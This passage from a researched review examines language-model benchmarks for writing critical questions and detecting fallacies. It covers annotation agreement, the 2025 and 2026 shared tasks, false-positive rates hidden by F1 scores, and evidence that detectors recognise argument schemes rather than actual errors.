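Annotators had to give a reason whenever they rejected a question. For an invalid question, they chose from five: its reasoning is poor, it is unrelated to the passage, it introduces a new concept, it would fit any text, or it contains no criticism. 61% of the questions were useful, 23% unhelpful and 16% invalid.

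The labels depend on fine judgements. For example, asking how the speaker defines "sufficient surpluses" is labelled useful, but asking how he defines "the developed world" is labelled unhelpful. After three rounds of improvements to the guidelines, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

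The ban on new concepts prevents a model from inventing accusations, but it could also penalise a question that raises a good suspicion. If a passage cites Pettifer and mentions no drug company, asking whether a rival manufacturer pays her introduces a new concept, even though her undeclared fees were one of the most important things to find out about her. Asking more generally whether she has a conflict of interest would be safer under these rules.

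### How a program scores a new question

A model being tested writes new, unlabelled questions. The scoring program compares each one with the labelled questions about the same passage and gives it the label of the closest match. One version measures closeness by converting each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing those lists. If no labelled question is close enough, the new one counts as "not able to evaluate", and people can label it by hand.

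A model writes three questions per passage and gets a third of a point for each useful one and nothing for an unhelpful or invalid one. Its average score over all the passages is therefore the share of its questions that are useful.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared several scoring methods with human judgements. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for the matching labelled question, its kappa with a person doing the same task was 0.57. They also had three models label questions directly, without labelled questions for comparison, and no model's agreement with people rose above 0.1. Rewording the instructions, adding examples and further training barely changed this.

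This is a problem when applying critical questions to new arguments. A benchmark can include dozens of labelled questions for each passage, but a chatbot's latest answer comes with none, so a program has to select the questions worth asking.

The researchers set aside 34 passages for testing, chosen for their balanced mix of labels, so only 43% of the original questions about them were useful. Eleven models with no special training then wrote questions about these passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 56.65% across three automatic scoring methods, followed by o4-mini with 54.14% and GPT-4o with 53.70%. These figures are probably a little low, because a question with no match counted as not useful.

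A model could score high without writing varied questions. Claude's questions were often just about what evidence supported a claim. They scored well partly because the claims they addressed needed evidence, whereas questions from two versions of Qwen 2.5 relied on similar formulas and scored lower.

### The 2025 shared task

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on writing critical questions, which thirteen research teams entered. It used the same 34 test passages. Entries were scored by the percentage of their questions that were useful, which the organisers call accuracy. The best score was 67.6%, while simple baseline prompts to two models scored 52.9% and 44.1%.

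Every team submitted three questions for each of 34 passages, or 102 in total. The winner, ELLIS Alicante, had 69 useful questions and the runner-up, COGNAC, had 64. A difference of five questions isn't much evidence that the winner's system is better, but its 15-question lead over the better baseline, which had 54, is more convincing.

Human labelling also changed the winner. In automatic scoring, ELLIS Alicante got 50.0%, behind COGNAC's 61.8%, because many of its questions had no close match. The organisers read those questions and found 18 more useful ones. Automatic scoring can therefore underrate a system that asks good, original questions.

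### The winning system

In the ELLIS Alicante system, a model called the Questioner reads the passage and writes eight candidate questions, four with the help of the passage's argumentation schemes and four without. The scheme information includes a definition and the general critical questions for each scheme. A Judge model then picks the best three. It is prompted to be strict and sceptical, and to treat repeated questions as a sign that the point is important. GPT-4o played both roles in the winning entry.

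Favero and colleagues did most of their experiments with smaller models that can run on a laptop, using Llama 3.1 8B as the Questioner and Gemma 2 9B as the Judge. To test how much the Judge contributes, they compared its choices with random choices and with perfect choices based on the labels. On the development passages, 55.9% of the randomly chosen questions were useful, compared with 59.3% of the Judge's choices and 93.5% of the perfect ones.

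The eight candidates usually included three useful questions, but the Judge was only slightly better than chance at finding them. This is consistent with models' failure to label questions directly. At least with these small models, choosing good questions was much harder than writing them.

### Did the schemes help?

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see what the part contributes. Favero and colleagues ran one on 79 development passages. In each version the Questioner wrote six candidates per prompt and the Judge picked three:

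| Use of schemes | Useful among all candidates | Useful among the Judge's three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| All schemes in one prompt | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Candidates from prompts with and without schemes, combined | 54.0% | 62.4% |

Schemes on their own didn't help. The best version combined candidate questions written with and without schemes, and 81% of the questions the Judge picked came from the prompt with schemes. The team concludes that schemes improve the questions, as long as the system uses them selectively.

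The ablation supports the weaker conclusion that the gain came from giving the Judge a different set of candidates to choose from, since the combined candidates were no better on average than those written without schemes. The Judge also had twelve candidates instead of six. The team doesn't report combining two sets written without schemes, which would have shown whether more candidates alone were enough. More candidates didn't always help, since the combined version did no better with sixteen than with eight. The 62.4% may also partly reflect the smaller set of passages used, because the combined version with twelve candidates averaged only 57.2% over three runs on all the development passages.

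Among the other teams, ELLIS Alicante, COGNAC and DayDreamer, all in the top four, reported that scheme information helped. Two lower-ranked teams tried it but left it out because it added too little, and one of them, Webis, found that it made the questions rigid and formulaic. The three higher-ranked teams also used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, while most lower-ranked teams used smaller models, and several teams found that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt. The ranking therefore can't show how much schemes contributed to the three teams' success.

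Schemes also tended to make questions less varied. COGNAC and DayDreamer had the least varied questions of any team, while ELLIS Alicante, which wrote half its candidate questions without schemes, had some of the most varied.

In the ablation, human annotators had already identified the schemes. A program that had to identify them itself would sometimes give the Questioner the wrong list, so any benefit from schemes would probably be smaller.

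### How systems in 2026 use these steps

Models released in 2026 seem to have no published scores on the critical-question test. The 67.6% describes what GPT-4o could do in 2025, and newer models may well do better. Researchers have started building the two steps into larger systems.

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) use argumentation schemes and their critical questions to examine how models reason about moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks the most prominent scheme in a model's argument from a list of thirteen, then rewrites the scheme's critical questions to mention the people, actions and stakes in the dilemma. It must not add facts that the dilemma doesn't contain. If none of the thirteen fits, it chooses from about 45 other schemes, some of which may have no critical questions.

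Only one model, Claude, identifies the scheme and writes its critical questions. Two models score the answers, and people review the cases where the two disagree about whether an answer failed. The scorers agree on this 89.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether Claude picked the right scheme. If it picked the wrong one, an argument might seem well defended only because nobody asked about its weak point.

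The essay tutor in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) adapts the Questioner and Judge instead. Its question writers work from a diagnosis of the student's essay, which includes weak parts of the argument. The Judge then picks one question, preferring those the student can answer without outside research. This makes sense for a tutor meant to make students think, but it would be a bad rule for checking the WHO comment, because someone has to look up what the WHO said.

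### A useful question is not a verdict

All these scores measure whether a question could challenge an argument, not whether the argument is good. Asking what evidence Pettifer has is equally useful whether she is guessing or has run a careful trial. The passage can be identical in both cases, so the question gets the same label. The answer determines whether her claim deserves belief, but the test doesn't require anyone to find it.

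A program could therefore score 100% on this test even if it could not tell a good argument from a bad one. A detector that treated any useful question as a sign of a fault would have a false-positive rate close to 100%, because almost every defeasible argument raises at least one. To judge an argument, a program also has to answer the questions and decide how much each answer matters.

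## How fallacy detectors work and how often they flag sound arguments

A fallacy detector labels an argument from its text alone, without working through the critical questions. For the comment "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO", it returns a label such as "appeal to authority" or "no fallacy" without checking what the WHO said. Detectors are therefore fast, and their output is easy to score, but they cannot use facts that the text leaves out.

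### Two designs

In the older design, researchers train a small language model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, as a classifier on texts that people have labelled. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the model so that the correct labels get higher scores. The finished classifier gives a new text whichever label scores highest. Its training includes no definition of a fallacy, so it can only use features of the wording that went with each label in the examples.

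In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) built a detector like this from RoBERTa. They trained it on 80% of a set of 2,688 labelled snippets from Reddit and US presidential debates.

The newer design needs no training examples. The user gives a large language model a list of fallacies and asks which one a text contains. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence told GPT-4 that its task was to detect a fallacy, and allowed five answers: slippery slope, appeal to authority, ad hominem, appeal to majority and none. Some tests leave out "none". One of the fallacy tasks that Ajjour and colleagues included in ArgBench has 13 possible labels and comes from a collection with no sound arguments, so it can't measure a false-positive rate.

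Either kind of detector can work in one step or two. A one-step detector chooses between the named fallacies and "none". In a two-step detector, one program decides whether there is a fallacy and another names it. On snippets kept back for testing, the macro F1 scores were:

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One step: four fallacies or none | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Two steps, first: fallacy or none | 0.80 | 0.51 |
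| Two steps, second: which of the four | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence recommend detecting fallacies in two steps, though part of the improvement must come from having fewer labels to choose between. Random guessing scored 0.46 at deciding whether there was a fallacy, and GPT-4 did little better. Giving RoBERTa the surrounding text as well lowered its score on all three tasks, even though context often separates a fallacy from a reasonable argument.

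### Where the labels come from

Labeling fallacies in ordinary text is slow, so in 2021 Saumya Sahai, Oana Balalau and Roxana Horincar started from fallacy labels that Reddit users had already given each other's comments. Crowd workers then checked each comment for one particular fallacy. This produced 1,708 fallacious comments and 1,650 sound ones, which several later benchmarks reuse.

For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 crowd workers to comment on 648 news articles. Each worker read an article, answered three questions about it and was then assigned to write a comment containing either one of eight fallacies or no fallacy. After writing a draft, the worker clicked a button to get advice and an example from GPT-4. Workers couldn't paste in the example, and they followed GPT-4's suggestion completely in only 3% of comments.

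This produced 4,576 fallacious comments and 3,130 sound ones, each labelled according to what its writer had been assigned to write. The method is a clever way to get a lot of data, but a worker told to write a slippery slope may write a more obvious one than somebody who believes the argument. Workers also sometimes failed to write a fallacy. Two linguists checked 237 of the comments and found 12 that looked fallacious but used the scheme properly.

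For *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) labelled a small set of 200 texts from existing collections. They discussed each text until they agreed, which took 12 minutes on average and up to half an hour for the hard ones. They recorded every defensible answer, including "no fallacy" where it applied. In one text, the writer argues that the last Democrat to win the New Hampshire primary won the general election, so this year's winner will too. A detector gets credit for calling this either a false cause or an oversimplified one.

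Deciding what counts as a fallacy is hard even with a written definition. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises don't entail its conclusion, and they say that a false premise alone doesn't make an argument fallacious. Yet they call it a fallacy to recommend a tin foil hat because it protects against mind control, and the reason they give is that the hat offers no such protection. By their own rule, that looks like just a false premise. They also accept the argument that people should wear masks on public transport because they could otherwise get infected, although its premise doesn't entail its conclusion. So the label depends a lot on whether an argument strikes the annotators as reasonable.

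### How far annotators agree

The linguists who checked CoCoLoFa also labelled 255 comments from the Reddit collection. They agreed poorly on whether a comment was free of fallacies. Cohen's kappa for the label "none" was 0.28 on CoCoLoFa and 0.14 on Reddit, and only hasty generalisation had lower agreement in both collections. Most of their disagreements on CoCoLoFa were about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all, rather than which one.

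In one comment, a worker wrote that lawmakers should follow the majority because that is what democracy is about. Both linguists recognised an appeal to authority, but one labelled it a fallacy and the other thought the writer was legitimately explaining what "democracy" means. A detector has to learn to distinguish fallacious appeals from legitimate ones using labels like theirs.

The annotators for *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) had much more time to resolve their differences. FadeIT is a competition on detecting fallacies in 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts labelled the posts in five rounds and met after each round to discuss their disagreements. They corrected mistakes but kept real differences of opinion, so the dataset has two complete sets of labels that count as equally valid. Each system's final score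 is the average of its scores against the two sets.

One post says that, according to an American study, a mutation spreads four times faster. Both experts labelled the post as vague and as an appeal to authority. One also labelled it as evading the burden of proof and as a hasty generalisation, while the other added the label "doubt", which means an attempt to undermine credibility. After five rounds of discussion, neither had persuaded the other.

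The best system scored an F1 of 0.56 at listing the fallacies in each post, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 60%. Some systems that prompted a language model found more fallacies but also raised many more false alarms. One had a recall of 68%, but only 28% of the labels it assigned were right.

These scores also depend on a broad definition of fallacy. Each expert marked nearly four fallacies per post on average, from a list of 20 that includes slogans and name-calling. In MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues count a slogan or an insult as a fallacy only when it serves as a premise of an argument. A detector trained on the Italian posts would therefore flag text that one trained on MAFALDA should not, even if both followed their labels correctly.

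### What an F1 score can hide

Yeh and colleagues report precision, recall and F1 for several detectors, but not false-positive rates. Those can be worked out, because the test set is known to have 481 fallacious comments and 317 sound ones. GPT-4o, for example, had a recall of 88%, so it caught about 423 fallacious comments. Its precision was 72%, so it must also have flagged about 165 sound comments, or 52% of them. The same calculation for other detectors gives:

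| Detector | Fallacies caught | Sound comments flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 89% | 28% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 52% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 82% | 39% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 21% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples in the prompt | 95% | 88% | 0.75 |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0.75 |

Adding a few examples to Llama's prompt raised its F1 from 0.55 to 0.75, but it also made Llama flag almost nine out of ten sound comments. A program that flagged every comment would have had the same F1. GPT-4o's two versions have equal F1 scores, even though one flags far more sound comments than the other. When most items in a test set are fallacious, as they are here, someone choosing a detector by F1 could easily pick one that flags nearly everything.

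The trained classifier did best, but it was tested on comments from the same source as its training data. A BERT model trained on the Reddit collection scored 0.73 on CoCoLoFa, slightly below the program that flags everything.

### Fourteen hand-built arguments

An early warning about how detectors treat sound arguments came from a test with only 14 arguments. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wrote two for each of seven schemes, a sound one that passed all of the scheme's critical questions and a fallacious one that failed at least one. In the sound appeal to an expert, a professor of virology says that sneezing can spread viruses. In the fallacious one, Stephen Hawking says that AI could end the human race. The sound appeal to common practice is that wearing black to a funeral is acceptable because most people do it, and the fallacious one is that speeding is acceptable for the same reason.

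They gave these arguments to the RoBERTa detector and to GPT-4:

| Detector | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies caught |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fallacy or none | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| RoBERTa, four named fallacies or none | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or none | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| GPT-4, four named fallacies or none | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

When GPT-4 only had to say whether an argument contained a fallacy, it flagged two of the seven sound arguments, both personal attacks. When the prompt named the four fallacies, it also flagged the sound slippery slope, the funeral argument and an appeal to the consensus of climate scientists. That fits the worry about checklists, since a list of names gives a model something to match arguments to. But RoBERTa changed in the opposite direction, and a difference of three out of seven arguments is weak evidence for either pattern.

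RoBERTa's results are more worrying because it had scored a macro F1 of 0.80 on the held-out snippets when deciding whether there was a fallacy. On these arguments, it flagged everything except three of the four personal attacks, and one of those three was fallacious. Its performance on Reddit comments and debate snippets didn't carry over to plainly worded arguments from elsewhere.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one argument labelled sound, a car salesman recommends a petrol car for its reliability but drives an electric one, and the conclusion is that his argument "is not valid". His choice of car is a good reason to doubt his sincerity, but it doesn't show that petrol cars are less reliable than he says, so GPT-4 had some reason to flag the argument. The other personal attack it flagged is harder to fault. The premise is that Steve has cheated in several past exams, and the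 conclusion is only that we should doubt his claim that somebody else copied from him in this one. His record is clearly relevant to that conclusion.

### Sound sentences from the web

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, ran a much larger test on nine language models. Their collection, SmartyPat-Bench, contains 502 fallacious posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions, such as why meteors always land in craters. They mixed these posts with 502 hand-checked sound sentences of similar length from two large collections of web text.

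All nine models had high false-positive rates and missed almost none of the fallacies. The low miss rate is less impressive than it seems, because a model that flags most arguments will rarely miss a fallacy, and because these fallacies were jokes that depend on the reader noticing the mistake.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering tended to flag even more sound sentences than models that answer directly. DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answer directly, had the best F1 scores. Claude 3.7, in its extended thinking mode, flagged the advice that beginners should start on a flat board as an accident fallacy, which means applying a general rule to a case it doesn't fit. Its reason was that the rule was too general, an objection that would apply to almost any advice.

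Xu and colleagues suggest that the models assume there must be a fallacy because the task is about fallacies. Boudry had the same worry about students whose professor tells them to look for fallacies. The explanation is plausible, and a longer chain of reasoning would give a model more chances to find an objection. But Xu and colleagues didn't test it, for example by telling the models that half the sentences contained no fallacy. Reasoning can't be the whole problem, since the reasoning model o3-mini came third on F1. Reasoning models were also generally better at naming the type of fallacy.

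The team then repeated the test with a new set of fallacies, generated from formal rules, and got similar results. The second test reused the same sound sentences, so it doesn't independently confirm the false-positive rates. Many of those sentences, like the advice about boards, are hardly arguments. A detector that flags them might do even worse on sound arguments that look like fallacies.

### The Touché task of 2026

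Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition on analysing arguments, takes all its arguments from the Reddit collection of 2021. It uses sound arguments chosen because their reasoning patterns could be confused with one of eight fallacies. For instance, a sound argument in the "authority" group makes a legitimate appeal to an authority, so a detector can't do well just by noticing that a comment cites somebody.

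Reddit comments often make no sense on their own, so the organisers rewrote each one to include what it needed from the thread's title and the comment it replied to. They call this version the base text. The task's main question was whether each argument was fallacious. The scores that Touché (2026) published imply a test set of 115 fallacious arguments and 118 sound ones. Here are some of the twelve ranked entries:

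| Rank | Team | Fallacies caught | Sound arguments flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grtsh | 78% | 17% | 0.807 |
| 2 | uzhcl-for-the-win | 63% | 13% | 0.751 |
| 3 | veritas | 67% | 19% | 0.737 |
| 7 | napiernlp | 77% | 31% | 0.734 |
| 10 | ooooooo | 92% | 55% | 0.665 |
| 12 | Organisers' baseline | 77% | 77% | 0.460 |

The best system flagged 20 of the 118 sound arguments (17%). With so few arguments, its long-run rate on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 25%. Even 25% is much better than GPT-4o's 52% on CoCoLoFa, whose sound comments were not chosen for their resemblance to fallacies.

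The organisers' baseline, a simple language-model entry, flagged 77% of both the sound and the fallacious arguments, so its flags gave no information about which were fallacious. This result shouldn't be taken as typical of language models, because the baseline also did badly in another part of the task, where detectors had to name the fallacy in arguments already known to be fallacious. It labelled about 100 of the 115 arguments as slippery slopes, when only 15 were. The result does show how badly a detector can perform when nobody has checked it on sound arguments.

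The second-placed entry, the most cautious of the twelve, flagged only 13% of sound arguments but missed 42 of the 115 fallacies (37%). The third-placed entry, based on RoBERTa, missed a third of them. The entries that caught the most fallacies also flagged the most sound arguments, so teams seem to have chosen different balances between the two kinds of error. Only the winner ranked near the top both at catching fallacies and at leaving sound arguments unflagged.

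The labels limit how much these rankings can show. The two linguists barely agreed on which comments in the Reddit collection were free of fallacies. Helwe and colleagues also found that some of its "sound" comments contain a different fallacy from the one the crowd workers were checking for. Some of the winner's 20 false positives may therefore have been correct.

### Why scores on the enhanced text are so high

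Teams could also enter systems that used a second version of each argument, which Touché calls the enhanced text. The best of these systems caught 97% of fallacies and flagged 5% of sound arguments, with a macro F1 of 0.957.

But whoever or whatever wrote the enhanced text already knew the correct labels. In the organisers' example, a commenter has given up on Hondas after a friend's car died early and the commenter's own needed its transmission repaired twice. In the base text, the commenter concludes that the brand is overrated. In the enhanced text, the commenter adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every single Honda ever made is the same. The comment's label is hasty generalisation, which the added text practically states.

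The rewriting left clues in the wording that a program could use without following the argument. One team entered a method that only counts the words in a text, giving more weight to rare ones, and ignores their order, so it can't follow an argument. It scored 0.875 on the enhanced text, higher than any system scored on the base text. Another word-counting program, which Touché lists outside the official ranking, scored 0.954 at naming the type of fallacy.

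The teams that entered both versions scored much higher on the enhanced text, but there is no reason to think their systems had become better at judging arguments. The team in second place on the base text rose from 0.751 to 0.944. Producing the enhanced text requires knowing beforehand which arguments are fallacious, so the base-text scores are the ones to use when judging how well a detector would work in practice.

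The organisers' baseline did worse on the enhanced versions, flagging 87% of the sound arguments even though these versions were written to make the answer clear.

### How many flags would be right

About half of the arguments in the Touché test set were fallacious, which is probably far more than in ordinary writing. As an illustration, suppose that the winning system kept its rates of 78% and 17% on 1,000 arguments of which only 100 were fallacious:

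- It would catch 78 of the 100 fallacious arguments.
- It would flag 17% of the 900 sound ones, which is 153.
- Only 78 of its 231 flags would be correct, or about 34%.

So about two out of three flags would be wrong, from the best system in the competition. The share of correct flags changes a lot with the share of fallacious arguments:

| Share of arguments that are fallacious | Share of flags that are correct |
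|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 4 | 60% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
| 1 in 20 | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% |

If one argument in ten were fallacious, a detector with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of about 2% for 80% of its flags to be correct. The more cautious second-place system would hardly help, since only about 36% of its flags would be correct.

The flags would still help decide which arguments a person should look at first, because a flagged argument would be more than three times as likely to be fallacious as one picked at random, and 97% of the unflagged ones would be sound. But they wouldn't be reliable enough to use for marking an answer down automatically.

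Both assumptions in the illustration could be wrong. The sound arguments in the test were deliberately difficult, so the system might flag fewer than 17% of ordinary ones. Nobody knows how common fallacies are, and the answer depends on how a fallacy is defined. The experts who labelled the Italian posts found several in a typical post, whereas Boudry thinks real fallacies are rare.

One test suggests that this problem also occurs with real comments. Yeh and colleagues had one of their linguists label 500 reader comments from the *New York Times*, then ran their detectors on them. Only 21% of GPT-4o's flags were correct when counting just the eight fallacies in CoCoLoFa, and 52% when counting any fallacy the linguist noticed. The trained BERT model, which had done well on CoCoLoFa's own test set, scored 18% and 45%. About half of the flags were wrong even by the broader count, though these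 figures rely on one person's judgement in a task where experts often disagree.

False positives also add up over a long text. Suppose that a chatbot's answer contains ten arguments, all of them sound, and that a detector has a 17% chance of flagging each one independently. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

A judge that rejected every answer containing a flag would reject about five out of six flawless answers of that length. It would reject longer flawless answers even more often, because they give more reasons that could be wrongly flagged.

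## Do detectors find the error or only recognise the pattern?

Suppose a detector labels every appeal to an expert as a fallacy, whether or not the expert is any good. It will catch every fallacious appeal to authority, and it will have a low false-positive rate if hardly any of the sound arguments in the test cite an expert. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that current detectors work a lot like this and that the usual benchmarks can't reveal it.

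Testing whether a detector finds the error or only recognises the pattern requires scheme-matched sound arguments, which use the same scheme as a fallacy but satisfy the critical question that the fallacy fails. If the fallacy cites a talk-show host on climate change, for example, its match cites a climatologist. A detector that only recognises schemes will flag both. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence ran this test with fourteen hand-written arguments, and Singh and colleagues ran it with more than a thousand machine-written ones.

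### What benchmarks count as sound

Singh and colleagues first had two annotators sort 183 items that four benchmarks label as free of fallacies. (Argotario, one of the four, collected its texts through a crowdsourcing game.)

| Benchmark | Items | Scheme-matched | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit collection | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
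| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |
| Total | 183 | 3 | 95 | 85 |

Only three items used the same scheme as a fallacy that the detectors look for. Almost half were fragments, questions or off-topic remarks rather than arguments. The annotators agreed on 86% of the items but agreed less well on which ones used the same scheme, so the count of three is uncertain.

The low count isn't surprising, because each fallacy label corresponds to one scheme, while a sound comment can use any of more than sixty. Someone told only to avoid fallacies has no reason to choose one of the eight schemes that matter for the test.

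When a benchmark has so few scheme-matched arguments, its overall false-positive rate is almost no guide to how often a detector wrongly flags them. A classifier that Singh and colleagues trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of the dataset's sound comments. If one in thirty of those comments is scheme-matched, the overall rate would have been between about 15% and 18% whether the classifier flagged all of the scheme-matched ones or none.

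Yeh and colleagues, who built CoCoLoFa, knew about part of this problem. They accepted the 12 comments that looked fallacious but used the scheme properly as a reasonable trade-off, because working through critical questions for every comment would have made a dataset of that size impractical. But the workers who wrote these comments were told to write a fallacy, so the comments probably still carry a fallacy label. A classifier trained on them learns to flag good uses of a scheme.

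Singh and colleagues found that their classifier labelled 77% of the fallacies it got wrong as "none", rather than as a different fallacy. They take this as a sign that it is good at naming fallacies but bad at detecting them. However, it could also have answered "none" because it didn't recognise the scheme, so these errors don't show which ability failed.

### One fallacy, two new arguments

For each fallacious comment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic, of similar length and in a similar casual style. One was scheme-matched. The other, the control, was meant to be equally sound but used a different scheme, chosen from those behind the other seven fallacies. Here is an invented example:

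| | Argument | Label if the detector only recognises schemes | Label if it finds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fallacy | A talk-show host says sea levels are rising, so they are. | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority |
| Scheme-matched | An oceanographer who measures sea levels says they are rising, so they are. | Appeal to authority | None |
| Control | Tide gauges at hundreds of ports around the world show the water rising, so sea levels are rising. | Hasty generalisation | None |

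Gemini wrote each argument from scratch. If it had edited the originals, most of the wording would have stayed the same, and a detector might have flagged the new versions because of that wording alone.

DeepSeek V3 then checked the results. It rejected 128 scheme-matched arguments, nearly all because they had switched to another scheme, and 58 controls. That left 655 scheme-matched arguments and 738 controls based on CoCoLoFa. Singh and colleagues released these, together with 776 arguments based on the Reddit collection, as the Scheme Foils dataset.

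### Why the labels matter more than the rate

The share of generated arguments that a detector flags depends partly on how the arguments were generated. A detector may flag more of Gemini's arguments if their prose is stiff or their reasoning slightly off, and a different prompt would change the rate. Singh and colleagues therefore rely mainly on which label the detector gives each argument.

Suppose a detector gives the original fallacy's label to 45 of 100 scheme-matched arguments and 5 of 100 controls, a difference of 40 points. If stiff prose adds three such labels to each group, the counts rise to 48 and 8, but the difference is still 40. Stiff prose might make a detector more likely to label anything Gemini writes a fallacy, but it wouldn't explain why the detector labels the oceanographer argument an appeal to authority and the tide-gauge argument a hasty generalisation.

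This reasoning assumes that any flaws affect both groups equally. The two groups were generated and checked differently, so Singh and colleagues go too far in saying that they differ only in their schemes. For the controls, they told Gemini to avoid everything characteristic of the original fallacy and to check that a reader would identify the new argument's type, which the prompt called by the name of a fallacy. The prompt for the scheme-matched arguments didn't include this check, so the controls may make their schemes more obvious. They also used DeepSeek to check whether the scheme-matched arguments satisfied their critical question, but didn't check this for the controls.

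### What the trained classifier did

The main classifier was ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. It flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own sound comments and 58.9% of the scheme-matched arguments. It gave the original fallacy's label to scheme-matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to controls.

For 85.9% of the controls, the detector chose the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used. It chose the original fallacy for only three of the 738 (0.4%), but that is unsurprising because Gemini had instructions to keep the original fallacy out of the controls. The 85.9% figure is much more informative, since a detector that found errors would have labelled most of the controls "none".

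The classifier therefore seems to rely heavily on the scheme, but probably not on the scheme alone. If it relied only on the scheme, both groups should have received their own scheme's label about equally often. The controls received it 86% of the time, and the scheme-matched arguments only about 41%. The controls' schemes were more obvious, which may explain part of the gap. The scheme-matched arguments also had to state good grounds for their conclusions, and this may have affected how the classifier labelled them.

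Singh and colleagues also tested whether the classifier did poorly only because the text was unfamiliar. On Reddit material, the CoCoLoFa-trained model flagged 16.3% of the ordinary sound comments and 42.9% of the scheme-matched arguments. If unfamiliar text were the problem, a model trained on Reddit should have had a smaller gap between the two rates, but it flagged 5.7% and 62.0%, a larger gap. RoBERTa, trained on CoCoLoFa, also had a larger gap than ModernBERT.

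The effect varied by fallacy. For six of the eight types, the two groups differed by 32 to 73 percentage points in how often they got the original label. The difference was about 11 points for appeals to nature and 19 for false dilemmas, both of which fit awkwardly into Walton's catalogue. On Argotario, the classifier flagged 79% of the sound appeals to authority but only 3 of the 44 sound generalisations. A detector can therefore flag sound arguments often for one scheme and rarely for another, which an overall false-positive rate doesn't show.

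### Are the new arguments really sound?

Three student volunteers judged 72 scheme-matched arguments to check whether Gemini had written subtle fallacies that the classifier was right to flag. They saw each argument's scheme and critical question, but not the classifier's results. By majority vote, they judged 67 of the 72 (93%) to be sound. The researchers had also hidden eight real fallacies among the arguments, and each volunteer caught six or seven.

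The classifier flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 CoCoLoFa-based arguments that the volunteers had confirmed. That is close to the 58.9% it flagged in the full set of 655, so bad arguments in that set can't explain much of the result.

The controls did worse, with a separate panel confirming only 31 of 40 as sound (77.5%), so some of the flags on controls were probably correct. But even if 22.5% of all the controls were real fallacies and the classifier labelled them all correctly, it would still have given about 82% of the sound controls the label for their scheme.

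Here, "sound" means only that the volunteers judged the text to give a good answer to one critical question. They didn't check whether the oceanographer exists, made the attributed claim or has undeclared funding, so an argument could be judged sound and still fail several of Walton's six questions.

The definitions also conflict. Yeh and colleagues count it as a fallacious appeal to authority when someone insists that a claim is true solely because a genuine expert said so, which makes the oceanographer argument a fallacy. Singh and colleagues count an appeal to authority as a fallacy only if the source isn't a real expert on the subject, and they told Gemini to fix such fallacies by adding the minimum credential needed. For this one type of fallacy, then, the classifier may have been applying the definition behind its training data.

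This can't explain the results for the other fallacies, and it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the detector. A detector that counts citing a qualified expert as a fallacy would flag many sensible arguments, including the chatbot's appeal to Pettifer, even if her evidence was excellent.

### Arguments that nobody wrote for the test

Singh and colleagues also looked for scheme-matched arguments among the benchmarks' real sound items. They picked 25 candidates by hand, and the annotators confirmed 10. With the three from the random sample, this made 13.

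| Type of item | Number | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme-matched sound arguments | 13 | 7 (54%) |
| Other sound arguments | 110 | 21 (19%) |
| Not arguments | 85 | 5 (6%) |

For six of the seven flagged arguments, the annotators had named the fallacy whose scheme the argument shared. The classifier labelled five of them with that fallacy. It labelled the sixth, which cited the scientific consensus on climate change, an appeal to majority.

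This is valuable evidence because Gemini wrote none of the text. But there were only 13 arguments, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%, and the researchers chose most of the candidates themselves.

Touché's 2026 competition offers a larger set of real comments, including sound arguments that its organisers chose because they resemble a particular fallacy. Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa-trained classifier on all 473 of these sound arguments. It flagged 26.2% as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of the Reddit collection's ordinary sound comments and 42.9% of Gemini's scheme-matched arguments based on that collection. Choosing sound arguments that resemble fallacies therefore made the test harder, but not as hard as using Gemini's arguments did.

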